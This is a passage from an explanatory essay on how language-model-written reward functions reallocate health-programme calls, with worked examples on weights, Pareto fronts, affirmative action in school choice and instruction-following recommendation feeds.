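| Low income, not older (A = 0, B = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Older, not low income (A = 1, B = 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither (A = 1, B = 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The poor young woman counts for 0 under the product but 1 under the sum, where a woman who meets both conditions counts for 2.

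The product and the sum reflect two readings of "and". In "low-income mothers and older mothers", it adds one group to another. In Python, "and" is true only when both conditions hold, which makes the group smaller. Among Behari and colleagues' requests, "both the youngest and oldest by age" needs an "or" in the code, because nobody is in both age groups, while "Marathi-speakers with middle-aged mothers" needs an "and". In their tests, when the language model had found all the right entries, it combined them in the same way as the reference function between 62% and 90% of the time, depending on the request.

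The sum and the "or" can also give the last call to different women. Suppose Asha and Bina are both older, and Bina is also poor. Under the "or", both count for 1, their indices stay at 0.73 and 0.42, and Asha gets the call. Under the sum, Bina's index doubles to 0.84 and she gets it. Under the product, Asha's index is zero, so she would get a call only if there were some to spare. If the supervisor meant that either condition was enough and that meeting both earned nothing extra, the sum and the product both give Bina a call that should go to Asha.

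Behari and colleagues' reference functions add 0.1 for everybody, so women who meet neither condition still get a reward above zero, and their prompt asks the language model to keep every reward positive. But at a ratio of 21 to 1, this does little to carry out the instruction to go on prioritizing everyone.

Even with a suitable formula, two groups may compete for the same calls. Verma and colleagues found that the Decision-Language Model's picks for such requests were unpredictable. Some strongly favoured one group, and some were worse for both than another candidate it could have picked. The researchers therefore gave the final choice to an adjudicator, a component outside the language model that selects among candidates by a stated rule.

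### Training a model to write the rewards

Running the loop for every request is slow because each candidate needs its own simulation. The loop also works best with a powerful commercial model, and a charity may not want to send its data to the company that runs one. In *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) instead trained Phi-3 Mini to write good reward functions at the first attempt. This model is small enough for an organisation to run on its own computers.

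They needed examples of better and worse reward functions, but human labels were too expensive, so they had another language model, GPT-4o mini, write 20 candidates for each of 190 requests. They simulated the candidates and drew 50 pairs per request, or 9,500 in total. For each pair, they asked GPT-4o mini ten times which candidate's outcome was closer to the request, which also showed how divided its answers were.

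The standard way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which adjusts a model to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely. The trouble is that the labels are unreliable. It is hard to judge a reward function without working out whom it will cause the planner to call, and a phrase like "older individuals" has no fixed meaning. Kim and colleagues' version, DPO-PRO, assumes that the votes are somewhat wrong in whichever direction is worst for the model's current opinion. If q is the share of votes for the first answer, and the model already leans towards that answer, training uses a lower figure:

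q − √(ρ × q × (1 − q))

The constant ρ sets how much to distrust the votes. When ρ is 0.1, a score of 0.90, from nine votes out of ten, shrinks to about 0.81 and still clearly favours the first answer. A score of 0.60, from six votes out of ten, shrinks to about 0.45, so training pushes slightly against that answer. The model can therefore become confident only where the votes were lopsided.

Kim and colleagues tested this on 2,100 simulated mothers with 210 calls a week, again using human-written reference functions. The Decision-Language Model, now running on Gemini 2.0, earned an average reward of 6,073, compared with 5,465 for ordinary DPO and 5,797 for the best version of DPO-PRO. They also used GPT-4o mini to judge whether each method's call lists beat those from a preferred function in the data. The Decision-Language Model's lists won 25% of the time, and the trained models' lists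 won between 12% and 18%. The paper describes DPO-PRO as comparable to the Decision-Language Model, which is fair for average reward but generous for the GPT-4o mini comparison. DPO-PRO's clearest advantage is speed, since the time it needs to write a function doesn't grow with the number of women.

It's harder to say whether the protection against noise works. When the researchers deliberately corrupted some of the votes, the average reward went up for every trained model, including those using ordinary DPO. They suggest that the original votes were already very noisy and that extra noise stopped the models from learning accidental patterns. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, ran the same task with a larger model, Llama 3 8B. When they added noise, the share of comparisons DPO-PRO won rose from 35% to 64%, while ordinary DPO's share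 fell from 55% to 45%. An organisation would need to know how noisy its labels were before choosing between the two methods.

The published examples show how a request can lead to bonuses for characteristics it doesn't name. When asked to prefer both young and elderly people, the model trained with ordinary DPO added separate bonuses for age, the three lowest levels of education and the three lowest income brackets. DPO-PRO dropped the income bonus but kept the education bonus. Kim and colleagues attribute the extra conditions to accidental correlations in the noisy votes.

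For a request to prioritize "midday calls and NGO-registered users", both models wrote functions that give a bonus only to women who meet both conditions, as in the product above. A woman registered through an NGO who prefers evening calls gets no bonus from either function. The bonuses in these examples are added to s rather than multiplied by it, which may be shorthand in the paper. If the code ran this way, the planner would receive the bonus whether or not the woman engaged, so calling her would be worth no more than before and the request would have no effect.

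Using a language model to compare options rather than write the formula has also worked elsewhere. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes a method that learns a reward function from a language model's preferences. In nearly all of its tests, the learned function matched the intended objective better than one that a language model wrote directly, but in one traffic task the directly written function matched better. The method needs many more queries to the language model.

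### Letting a language model hand out the help itself

In all these systems, the language model sets the weights and a separate planner decides whom to call. A simpler design would have the language model choose from the list of women.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested 20 language models in a role like this. Each model handed out a long series of mathematics and reading questions, which counted as work opportunities, to 12 smaller language models of varying ability. The researchers measured efficiency as correct answers relative to their cost. They measured fairness as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so a fairness of 1 means every recipient got the same number of questions. The overall score is efficiency multiplied by fairness.

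DeepSeek-V3 scored highest of the 20 models, at 30.1, but two simple rules beat it. Giving each question to whoever had received the fewest so far, with ties going to the best performer, scored 36.5. Choosing among the recipients with the best returns scored 31.2. Handing out questions at random scored 27.6, better than 15 of the models.

The allocations were also easy to sway. Shi and colleagues added threats of a penalty for inequality to the instructions for ten of the models. Claude Sonnet 4's fairness rose from 0.49 to 0.72, while its efficiency fell from 69 to 51. On average, threats and promises of reward each raised fairness by 0.08, though promising DeepSeek-V3.1 a reward for equal shares made its allocations less equal. More worryingly, limiting DeepSeek-V3's answers to a single sentence cut its fairness from 0.59 to 0.45. An engineer might add a length limit just to save money,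 though it has nothing to do with who deserves what.

The recipients were computer programs, so the scores can't show how well a model would divide help among people. But if a health programme worked this way, any edit to the instructions could change how calls were divided, even if the edit didn't concern priorities.

Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) studied the judgements behind such choices in *Fair Like Us?*. They told each language model that it was one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure, and asked whether it found its own share acceptable or, in other versions, whether it would like to swap. They compared the answers with those of 150 people who had answered the same questions. The main models agreed with their human counterparts between 55% and 67% of the time, and newer or larger models did no better. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent, agreed 61% of the time.

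The models were usually stricter than the people. When everyone's treasure was visible, people accepted 86% of the shares that were worth at least a quarter of the treasure or met one of two weaker standards, while GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 19%. Han and colleagues point out that strictness has a drawback, because there is often no perfectly fair division when items can't be split.

The study also examined the written reasoning of three models and found that the wording of the question largely determined the standard they applied. When a model saw only its own share and had to say whether it was acceptable, it usually checked whether it had at least a quarter of the total value. When it had to decide whether to swap, it mostly considered its own gain. But the models usually recognised a division in which nobody would prefer another's share, however the question was worded. The study covers only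 judgements about one's own share, in a setting where nobody is needier than anyone else, so it tells us only a limited amount about how a model would ration calls to mothers. Even so, a supervisor who rephrased her question could change the model's standard without meaning to.

A reward function written as code at least stays the same from week to week, and anyone who can read Python can see that it leaves out women with no income. Most health workers can't read Python, so Behari and colleagues also have the language model explain each function in plain English. In the worked example in their prompt, the code favours women who are in both the oldest age group and the highest income bracket, but the sample explanation mentions only age.

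## Why people the request did not mention can lose

Even when the code captures a request correctly, following it can leave other people worse off. Four things cause these losses: a budget too small to help everyone who would benefit, characteristics that tend to occur together, a favoured group that gains less from each call, and a cut-off in the ranking, where a small change in weights can redirect many calls. All four appear in an invented example with ten calls.

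### Ten calls for a hundred people

A programme has 100 people and can make ten calls this week. A call does more for some people than for others:

| People | Number | Engaged weeks gained from a call |
|---|---|---|
| Low income, low education | 5 | 0.5 |
| Low income, low education | 35 | 0.2 |
| High income, high education | 5 | 0.5 |
| High income, high education | 35 | 0.2 |
| Mixed | 20 | 0.1 |

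Ten of the mixed cases have a low income and a high education, and the other ten have the reverse.

The default policy counts everyone's weeks equally, so it calls the ten people who each gain 0.5 weeks, for a total of 5.0. Five of them are poor with little schooling, and five are well off and highly educated.

A supervisor then asks the system to prioritize people with low incomes, and the new reward function doubles their rewards. The top five low-income people now score 1.0, and the next 35 score 0.4. The five well-off people on the list still score 0.5, which is enough to keep their places, so the request doesn't change who is on the list.

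If the reward function multiplies by 3 instead, the next 35 people score 0.6 and overtake the highly educated people, who score 0.5. Five calls then move from highly educated people to low-income people. Low-income people gain 5 × 0.2 = 1.0, highly educated people lose 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, and the total falls from 5.0 to 3.5. The switch happens at a weight of 2.5, where 0.2 × w = 0.5.

No highly educated person now gets a call, although the supervisor never mentioned education. That includes the ten highly educated people with low incomes, whom she meant to favour. Their score rises from 0.1 to 0.3, but the same weight also multiplies the scores of the 40 people with low income and low education, so no weight on income can move the ten past that group and into the top ten.

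### What each cause contributes

With 100 calls, nobody in the example would lose. A few extra calls would not help the five people who lose, because at a weight of 3, all 40 people with low income and low education rank above them. The eleventh call would go to another person who gains 0.2, and the programme would need 45 calls to reach all five.

The losses to well-off people and to highly educated people involve the same five people, grouped first by income and then by education, so the two losses should not be added together. If education were unrelated to income, the same five calls would move, but on average half of the losers and half of the new recipients would be highly educated. Each education group would then have a net loss of 0.75. Because education and income are correlated, highly educated people instead lose 2.5 and the other group gains 1.0.

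A characteristic uncorrelated with the one in the request can still matter if it affects how much people gain from a call. In *Balancing Act*, Verma and colleagues generated some populations in which three features, A, B and C, were independent of one another, and people with low values of B gained more from calls. One published prompt compares two candidate reward functions for a request to favour low values of A. The first counts everyone's engagement, with a bonus for low A, and the second counts only the engagement of people with the very lowest A. Neither function uses B, but people with the lowest B have 22% less utility (engaged time) under the second than under the first. This is probably because the second function leaves the planner far fewer people to choose from, so it can't be as selective in choosing those who gain most from calls.

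The programme's total loss depends on how much people differ in what they gain from a call. If the 35 low-income people also gained 0.5 each, the total would stay at 5.0 wherever the calls went. The highly educated would still lose 2.5, and any weight above 1 would be enough to cause that loss. The gap in gains therefore makes moving the calls more wasteful overall, but it also protects the people on the list until the weight is high enough to overcome it.

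The size of the weight also limits the damage. A call moves to a favoured person only if her gain times the weight is at least the gain it displaces. At a weight of 3, each moved call must do at least a third as much good as before. At the 21-to-1 ratio in Behari and colleagues' reference functions, it needs to do only about 5% as much. If the next low-income people in line had gained only 0.03 engaged weeks each, a weight of 21 would have taken 2.5 engaged weeks from highly educated people and given low-income people only 0.15.

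The sudden jump at 2.5 comes from the cut-off and from the 35 people tied just below it. If the first five of them gained 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, the calls would move one at a time, at weights of 1.25, 1.43, 1.67, 2 and 2.5. Such ties can occur in a call programme. In ARMMAN's first field trial, women in the same cluster shared their transition probabilities, so those in the same state had the same Whittle index. A small weight that lifted one cluster above another could have moved many women at once.

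### Keeping the groups' results apart

A single total doesn't show who gained and who lost. Multi-objective reinforcement learning avoids this by keeping several results separate. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, describe a planner that receives a vector of rewards at each step, with one number for each objective. The objectives might be speed and cost, but Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, treat each number as the return to one user of the system. Each number can also represent a group. With low-income people first and high-income people second, the default policy in the ten-call example has the vector (2.5, 2.5), and the policy with a weight of 3 has (3.5, 0).

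To say which vector is better, somebody has to decide how much each group matters. The usual method is to multiply each entry by its group's weight and add up the results. With a weight of 2 on low-income people and 1 on everyone else, the default scores 7.5 and the alternative 7.0. With a weight of 3 on low-income people, the default scores 10.0 and the alternative 10.5.

Some comparisons don't need weights. One policy dominates another if every group does at least as well under it and at least one group does better. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. In the example, it includes every option from moving no calls to moving all five:

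| Calls moved | Low-income gain | High-income gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 3.5 |

(The front also continues in the other direction, with calls moving from poor people to well-off ones.)

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) restates a classical result that the policy with the highest weighted sum is always on the Pareto front if every weight is above zero. This means that no group in the sum can gain without another losing, but it doesn't protect any particular group. The policy in the last row of the table is on the front and leaves high-income people with no calls. Fan and colleagues point out that even equal weights can leave someone with nothing, because giving one person 10 and another 0 produces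 a higher sum than giving both 4.

If a weight is zero, the guarantee no longer holds. In the earlier example, this is how the spare call could go to Chitra, who gained nothing from it, while Asha went without.

### Why a weight is a poor control

No weight reliably produces the row in which two calls move, though a supervisor who looked at the table might decide that row was about right. Each call that moves adds 0.2 × w to the weighted sum and subtracts 0.5, so it is worth moving either all five calls or none. The exception is w = 2.5, where all six rows tie and the choice depends on how the software breaks ties.

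*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) proves more generally that, in the standard models of planning over time, the vectors of all possible policies fill a shape with flat sides and sharp corners. The corners are deterministic policies, which always do the same thing in the same situation. As a weight rises, the best policy stays at one corner for a while and then jumps to another. In the ten-call example, moving no calls and moving all five are corners, and the four rows between them lie along the edge that joins them.

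The planner could reach the points in between by mixing policies. Using the default list three weeks out of five and the other list the remaining two would move two calls a week on average. But Fan and colleagues warn that a mixture can be fair on average and still produce an unfair result every time. In their example, a policy picks one of two people at random and gives that person everything. Each can expect 0.5, but one of them always gets nothing. Guaranteeing both slightly less than 0.5 lowers the average a little but seems much fairer.

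Weights work even worse when the planner has only a few fixed policies to choose from and can't mix them. Suppose the options are the default, with a vector of (2.5, 2.5), the policy with (3.5, 0), and a compromise with (2.8, 1.5). None dominates another. The compromise beats the default only if the weight on low-income people is above 3.33, but at any such weight the policy with (3.5, 0) beats both, so the compromise never wins. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives a similar example, and *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of test problems in resource allocation, found that weighted sums do badly when the front curves inwards like this. Scoring each policy by its distance from an ideal result worked better.

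This matters for systems that rely on language models because they produce short lists of candidates, 20 per request in *Balancing Act*. *VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2025), which presents a method for steering an allocation system in plain language, states as a theorem that every policy on the Pareto front is the best one for some weight. This is true if mixtures can fill the gaps, but if they can't, the compromise above is a counterexample.

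The effect of a weight also depends on the units used. Li and colleagues note that an objective with a much larger scale than the others can dominate the sum even with a small weight. If a programme recorded one group's listening in seconds and another's in engaged weeks, and weighted them equally, the sum would depend almost entirely on the first group.

Finally, few people have opinions precise enough to set a weight. Valuing a poor woman's engaged week at 2.4 times a richer woman's leaves the ten-call list unchanged, but valuing it at 2.6 times takes five calls away from the highly educated. Roijers and colleagues argue that weighing hypothetical trade-offs in advance is much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. A supervisor could probably pick a row from the table above without much trouble.

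A real Pareto front would have far more than six rows, though, and it doesn't show which one to pick. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) therefore look for a few policies that cover the main choices. They consider a family of rules for combining groups' results, from adding them all up to counting only the group that does worst, and note that a small change in the rule can produce a very different policy. In their test on ARMMAN data, one policy alone scored at least 92% of the best available under every rule in the family. Yet the three policies they shortlisted treated women of different ages and education levels quite differently, so a good overall score doesn't settle which women get the calls.

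### The income and education shift in simulation

Highly educated people lost out after the prompt "Prioritize agents with low income", which Verma and colleagues attribute to correlations between features. Their simulated programmes had 2,100 people and 210 calls a week over 12 weeks, and the Decision-Language Model chose the reward function. Across 18 requests, each favouring one or two groups, total utility fell by an average of 6.2% compared with the default policy.

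The simulated people had the incomes, ages and education levels of real ARMMAN beneficiaries, but the effects of the calls were synthetic because ARMMAN had made too few calls to estimate the real effects well. The researchers gave each characteristic a weight for how strongly it changes a call's effect, then added random noise. Taken in the order the paper lists them, these weights make calls more effective for people with low incomes and for people with more education. In one of the three datasets, education matters far more than income.

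Highly educated people may have been receiving calls that a request could take away partly because the researchers assumed that calls helped them most. ARMMAN's deployed system instead favoured women with little or no schooling, so a request could take fewer calls from the highly educated. In that system, the same prompt could have a smaller effect or take calls mainly from a different group. A woman who lost her place would still receive the recorded messages and could ask for a call herself.

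Xiong and Tambe's simulation, also with invented call effects, shows that a mild preference can change an allocation a lot. Their method keeps the existing reward and has a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, add small bonuses to it. They simulated 800 mothers and allowed 400 calls a week, far more calls per mother than ARMMAN's budget allows. The default policy gave 22% of the calls to low-income mothers, and a preference for low-income mothers raised this to 75%. The published prompt set a target of only 50% and specified bonuses of around 0.02, compared with a reward of 0.8 for an engaged week and 0.2 for any other.

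The swing may have been so large partly because the 800 mothers came in eight types of 100 identical women, so a small bonus could move all 100 women of a type across the cut-off. The default's strong tilt towards high incomes also follows from the invented numbers. For disengaged women of the same age and education, a call had the same immediate effect at either income level. But women with high incomes were less likely to come back without a call and more likely to stay once they returned, so the benefit of calling them lasted longer.

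All six preferences that Xiong and Tambe tested reduced total utility, sometimes only slightly. In one published run that favoured older mothers, their share of calls rose from 47.6% to 53.3% and total utility fell by 0.7%.

### When the chosen reward function is dominated

In the ten-call example, the highly educated lose because the planner follows the weights exactly. Verma and colleagues also found losses that no trade-off required. For requests that named two groups, they plotted how each group did under all 20 candidate reward functions. Sometimes the language model picked a candidate on the Pareto front that strongly favoured one of the groups, as it did for a request to prioritize old age and low education. In many other cases it picked a dominated candidate, meaning that another candidate would have been better for at least one group and no worse for the other.

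Some of these choices hurt a group named in the request. In the published example, the prompt was to prioritize older people and people with low incomes, but the chosen function strongly benefited one group and left the other worse off than under the default policy. Across all twelve two-group requests in the simulations based on ARMMAN data, the named group that did worse ended up 5.3% below the default on average, while the other gained about 11.5%.

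The classical guarantee about positive weights doesn't prevent this, because the language model isn't maximizing a weighted sum of the two groups' results. It writes candidate reward functions and then selects one as the best fit, and either step can go wrong. In one published example, the prompt was for a reward function that focuses on "the young mothers by age". The model's function counts only the engagement of women who finished their schooling between the sixth and ninth grades. It uses entry 7 in the list of characteristics, which records education, instead of entries 0 to 4, which record age group. A planner using that function would give no weight to the engagement of a 19-year-old who had passed tenth grade.

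## When priority hurts the group it was meant to help

The named groups in those simulations ended up worse off because the language model had chosen a poor reward function. In school admissions, giving a group priority can leave that group worse off even when the software follows its rules perfectly.

Many cities let families rank public schools and then assign places centrally. Each school has a priority order over students, based on criteria such as test scores or distance from home. An affirmative action policy changes that order to favour some students. Economists call the favoured students "minority" students and the rest "majority" students, although the policy may be based on income or neighbourhood.

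### Deferred acceptance

Most of these systems use student-proposing deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. A computer runs it on the lists that families submit:

1. Each student applies to her first choice.
2. Each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest.
3. Each rejected student applies to her next choice. That school compares her with the students it is already holding, and may drop one of them to make room.
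4. When there are no more rejections, the provisional places become final.

A student has justified envy if she prefers another school to her own and that school has admitted someone with lower priority there. A matching (an assignment of students to schools) is stable if no student has justified envy, would rather have no place than the one she got, or is kept out of a school she prefers while it has an empty seat. Che, Grenet and He (2025) explain in their survey of the field, *Allocating Students to Schools*, that deferred acceptance always produces a stable matching in which every student does at least as well as in any other stable matching, and that no student can gain by lying about her preferences.

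### Three students and three schools

Suppose m1 and m2 are minority students and a is a majority student. There are three schools with one seat each.

| Student | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | s1 | s2 | s3 |
| m2 | s3 | s1 | s2 |
| a | s1 | s3 | s2 |

School s1 ranks m2 first, then a, then m1. School s3 ranks a first, then m2, then m1. The order at s2 won't matter.

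In the first round, students m1 and a apply to school s1, and student m2 applies to s3. School s1 keeps student a and rejects m1, who gets a place at s2. So students a and m2 get their first choices, and m1 gets her second.

To help minority students, s1 now raises m1 above a, so that its order is m2, m1, a:

1. Students m1 and a apply to s1 as before, but this time s1 keeps m1 and rejects a.
2. Student a applies to s3, which ranks a above m2 and rejects m2.
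3. Student m2 applies to s1, which ranks her above m1 and rejects m1.
4. Student m1 applies to s2 and gets in.

| Student | Before the policy | After the policy |
|---|---|---|
| m1 | s2 (second choice) | s2 (second choice) |
| m2 | s3 (first choice) | s1 (second choice) |
| a | s1 (first choice) | s3 (second choice) |

Nobody gains, and both m2 and a are worse off. With the extra priority, m1 held the seat at s1 long enough to push a out, which started the chain that made m1 lose the seat again. In the lecture *Axiomatic Affirmative Action Design in School Choice*, Pápai (2023) uses "interrupter" for a student like m1, whose application makes a school reject someone else before it rejects her too.

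### Kojima's theorem

A mechanism is a rule that produces a matching for every possible set of preferences and priorities. It is responsive if strengthening the affirmative action policy never makes a minority student worse off without making another better off. Strengthening a priority-based policy means raising minority students' priority relative to majority students without changing the order within either group. Fuhito Kojima proved in 2012 that no stable mechanism is responsive to priority-based affirmative action. He proved the same for quotas, which cap the number of majority students a school can admit.

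The three-student example doesn't quite prove this. Before the policy there was a second stable matching, with m2 at s1, m1 at s2 and a at s3, which is where the students ended up afterwards. If a stable mechanism had chosen this matching from the start, raising m1's priority would have harmed nobody.

Suppose instead that s1 originally ranks a first, then m2, then m1, and that the policy moves both minority students above a. The only stable matching before the policy gives a and m2 their first choices, and the only one after it gives them their second choices. Since m1 is at s2 in both matchings, the policy makes m2 worse off without helping m1 under every stable mechanism.

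The theorem shows that for any stable mechanism, there is some combination of preferences and priorities in which a stronger policy hurts the group it was meant to help. A school district therefore can't eliminate the risk by switching to another stable mechanism. The theorem doesn't establish how often this harm occurs.

Kojima (2012) makes a more dramatic claim in the abstract of *School choice*, that a policy can inevitably hurt every minority student. The quota example that Che and colleagues take from Kojima has only one minority student. At the start, all three students have their first choice, with two majority students in the first school's two seats and the minority student in the second school's only seat. The first school then limits itself to one majority student. The majority student it rejects takes the minority student's seat at the second school, and the minority student ends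 up at the first, which she likes less. Under deferred acceptance, higher priority can't hurt a lone minority student in this way, so an example with priorities needs at least two minority students.

Giving up stability doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kojima showed that it also affects top trading cycles, a mechanism in which students in effect trade their priorities at different schools. Jiao and Tian (2018), in *Two further impossibility results on responsive affirmative action in school choice*, found the same problem in two mechanisms designed to make deferred acceptance more efficient. According to Pápai, Battal Doğan introduced the first responsive mechanism in 2016. It is for policies that reserve seats for minority students, and treats certain students like m1 as majority students so that they don't start a pointless chain.

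### How often it happens

Jiao, Shen and Tian (2021), in *When is the deferred acceptance mechanism responsive to priority-based affirmative action?*, showed that deferred acceptance is safe, or "responsive", if and only if the schools' original priorities and capacities contain no "cycle" of a certain kind. In the simplest cycle, one school ranks students m2 and a above student m1, and another ranks a above m2.

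This condition is demanding because cycles can exist even when all schools rank students identically. In the modified example, s1 and s3 can both start with the order a, m2, m1, as they might if they used the same exam. The harm arises because only s1 adopts the policy. If s3 also adopted it, m2 would keep her place at s3 and m1 would get into s1. But a cycle means only that some set of preferences would lead to harm, which the actual students may not have.

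In simulations for *Effective affirmative action in school choice*, Hafalir, Yenmez and Yildirim (2013) found that quotas commonly harmed minority students. They proposed replacing quotas with reserves, which give minority students first claim on a certain number of seats but let majority students take any left over. Reserves can also backfire, through a chain much like the one above. But Che and colleagues report that in the simulations, reserves helped minority students on average, with up to 30% of them better off than with no policy.

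Results on large markets are more reassuring. *On the Equivalence of Two Competing Affirmative Actions in School Choice* (Liu, 2021) showed that under deferred acceptance, quotas and reserves lead to the same matching when there are enough schools. This alone doesn't show that either is harmless, but economists have also proved that, under similar conditions, a reserve is very unlikely to hurt any minority student when there are many schools.

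Feng and Liu's (2022) results in *On the Asymptotic Performance of Affirmative Actions in School Choice* depend on three conditions: there must be more seats than students, no school can be vastly more popular than another, and the number of reserved seats must grow more slowly than the square root of the number of schools. In such a market, two students hardly ever apply to the same school with reserved seats, so the policy rarely displaces anyone. The results offer little reassurance to a district that reserves a fifth of the seats at a few sought-after schools, because its situation is very different.

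### Regaining responsiveness by weakening stability

Kitahara and Okumura (2026), in *School Choice Problems with Priority Adjustments*, keep each school's original priority order alongside the policy's adjusted order. They count a student's envy of another's place as justified only if the envious student ranks higher in both orders. They call a matching "weakly stable" if it has no justified envy, wastes no seats and gives nobody an unacceptable place.

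In the first version of the three-student example, the original matching is still weakly stable after the policy. Student m1 envies a, but only the adjusted order at s1 ranks her above a.

Their mechanism starts by running deferred acceptance with the adjusted order, which gives the harmful result above. It then finds the schools that never rejected anyone, makes the places there final, and removes those students and schools. Here m1 is fixed at s2. The remaining students go through deferred acceptance again with the same lists, except that if a removed student wanted a remaining school, anyone she outranks there in both orders can no longer apply to it. Student m1 wanted s1, but she doesn't outrank a or m2 there in both orders, so they can still apply. With m1 removed, a gets s1 and m2 gets s3, so everyone has the same place as before the policy.

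Kitahara and Okumura prove that this mechanism is responsive for any preferences and any strict priorities. If a group includes every student whose priority the policy raised over someone else's, a stronger policy that leaves some members worse off will always leave at least one other member better off.

This doesn't guarantee that anyone gains. In the example the policy has no effect, and m1 could reasonably complain that s1 admitted someone it now officially ranks below her. It also doesn't protect each favoured student. In an example from the paper, strengthening the policy moves one favoured student from her last choice to her first and another from her second choice to her last. The stronger policy also ranks the student who gains above the student who loses at one school. The proof assumes that priorities have no ties, but many districts put large numbers of students in the same priority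 class and separate them by lottery.

### Evidence from school admissions

New York's specialized high schools admit around 5,000 students a year based on a single test. The city's Discovery Program reserves some seats for disadvantaged students, who must attend a three-week summer course to accept one. The city first runs deferred acceptance for the general seats, then runs it again for the reserved seats, considering only disadvantaged students who didn't get a place in the first round.

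Faenza, Gupta and Zhang (2022), in *Discovering Opportunities in New York City's Discovery Program*, analysed admissions data from 2005–06 to 2016–17. They compared assignments under the programme, which reserves seats for disadvantaged students, with those from deferred acceptance without reserved seats. Under the programme, the roughly 500 disadvantaged students with the best scores tended to get schools they liked less, while those ranked from about 500 to 2,200 did better. A high scorer who wins a general seat at her third choice can't compete for a reserved seat at her first, which may go to someone with a lower score. The programme therefore gives some students a reason to do worse on the test.

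About 650 disadvantaged students a year were affected by justified envy within the disadvantaged group, where a student prefers the place given to someone with a lower score. Such a student could still have a better place than she would have had without any reserved seats, so this figure isn't the number the programme made worse off. The programme admitted more disadvantaged students than two alternatives with the same number of reserved seats, so it would look like the best of the three if judged only by headcount.

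These findings rely on the assumption that students care more about which school they attend than about avoiding the summer course. This seems likely for most students, but the city doesn't ask them which matters more. Kojima's theorem doesn't cover the New York result, because the programme isn't stable. The problem comes from filling the seats in two separate rounds, and Faenza and colleagues recommend filling them together.

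Boston set aside half the seats at each school for children who lived within walking distance, but local children as a whole gained almost nothing because of the order in which seats were filled. Che and colleagues explain that the city filled the reserved seats first, often with local children who would have won a place anyway. The remaining local children then did badly in the competition for the open seats.

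Priority can also hurt students by getting them into the school they asked for. Chicago's selective high schools fill 30% of their seats purely by students' priority and divide the rest equally among four socioeconomic tiers (Echenique and Yenmez, 2015). In *Increasing Access to Selective High Schools through Place-Based Affirmative Action*, Barrow, Sartain and de la Torre (2020) compared applicants just above and just below the admission cut-offs. For students from poorer neighbourhoods, a place lowered their grades and their chance of attending a selective college.

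Angrist, Pathak and Zárate (2023), in *Choice and Consequence*, also found lower mathematics scores. They attribute the loss to the fact that many of these students would otherwise have gone to a particularly effective group of charter schools. They argue against the explanation that the students struggled among stronger classmates, because the pattern was similar for applicants unlikely to benefit from affirmative action. Under either explanation, the assignment gave students schools they had ranked highly, so no improvement to the matching rule would have prevented the loss.

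### Can a single ranked list do this?

The chain of displacements in the three-student example needs several schools, students who want different ones, and a displaced student who can displace someone else. A list of women to call has none of these. If there are K identical calls and the top K women get them, a woman who drops off the list can't displace anyone else, because there is no second list.

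Such a list is safe for the favoured group. If a request raises low-income women above others without changing the order within that group, no low-income woman has more people ahead of her than before, so none can lose a call. In the earlier ten-call example, the ten highly educated people with low incomes received no calls either before or after the request.

The proof fails if the request changes the order within the favoured group. Multiplying every low-income woman's Whittle index by the same number preserves that order. But the sum formula for "low-income mothers and older mothers" can change it, so a woman who is both low-income and older may get a call that would otherwise have gone to a woman who is only low-income.

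Everything in the school example could also happen in a programme that rationed several kinds of help. Suppose it offered home visits, phone calls and places in a support group, ranked women differently for each, and let anyone who missed out on one compete for the next. Raising one low-income woman's priority for home visits could then leave her with the same help she would have had anyway, while another low-income woman lost the kind of help she preferred.

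## Recommendation systems that follow instructions

Instagram users can type a request to see more or less of a subject, and the software changes their feed, often on the same day. Recommendation systems therefore provide field evidence that deployed software acts on written instructions. The call-list research lacks such evidence because ARMMAN's callers had no way to type a request.

A phone call uses up part of a fixed budget, but a video doesn't run out when somebody watches it, and every user has her own ranking. If one person asks for painting videos, everybody else's feed can stay exactly as it was. Her request can still affect other people by three routes:

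- Creators compete for limited exposure. People have only so much time to watch, so an extra view for a painter usually means one fewer for somebody else.
- A company can change its ranking rule for everyone, in which case one person's demand alters every feed.
- The model behind the rankings learns from everyone's behaviour, so what one group watches can change what the model predicts for others.

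The effect on creators is easy to miss because each request moves only a few views. Suppose 1,000 people each watch 100 videos a day. If one of them asks for painting videos and gets five extra, other creators lose five views out of 100,000. If all 1,000 ask, other creators lose 5,000 views, and one whose videos usually appeared near the bottom of people's feeds could lose most of her audience.

### How a written interest changes a feed

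Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, describe the system that Meta uses for this on Instagram and Facebook. Parts of it have been running for more than a year, and in June 2026 Instagram extended its personalization controls to the main feed, as Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, reported. It works roughly as follows:

1. A language model reads a user's recent activity and proposes interests in plain words, such as "reality TV". The software keeps a proposed interest only if at least three events in her history support it.
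2. The user sees a selection of these interests. She can remove one or type a new one, and her edits override anything the model infers later.
3. For each interest she adds, the software looks for matching videos in four ways. It searches for the words themselves, finds videos that attract the same people as ones she has already watched, compares numerical summaries of content, and uses a generative model. A filter then rejects videos that are off the subject.
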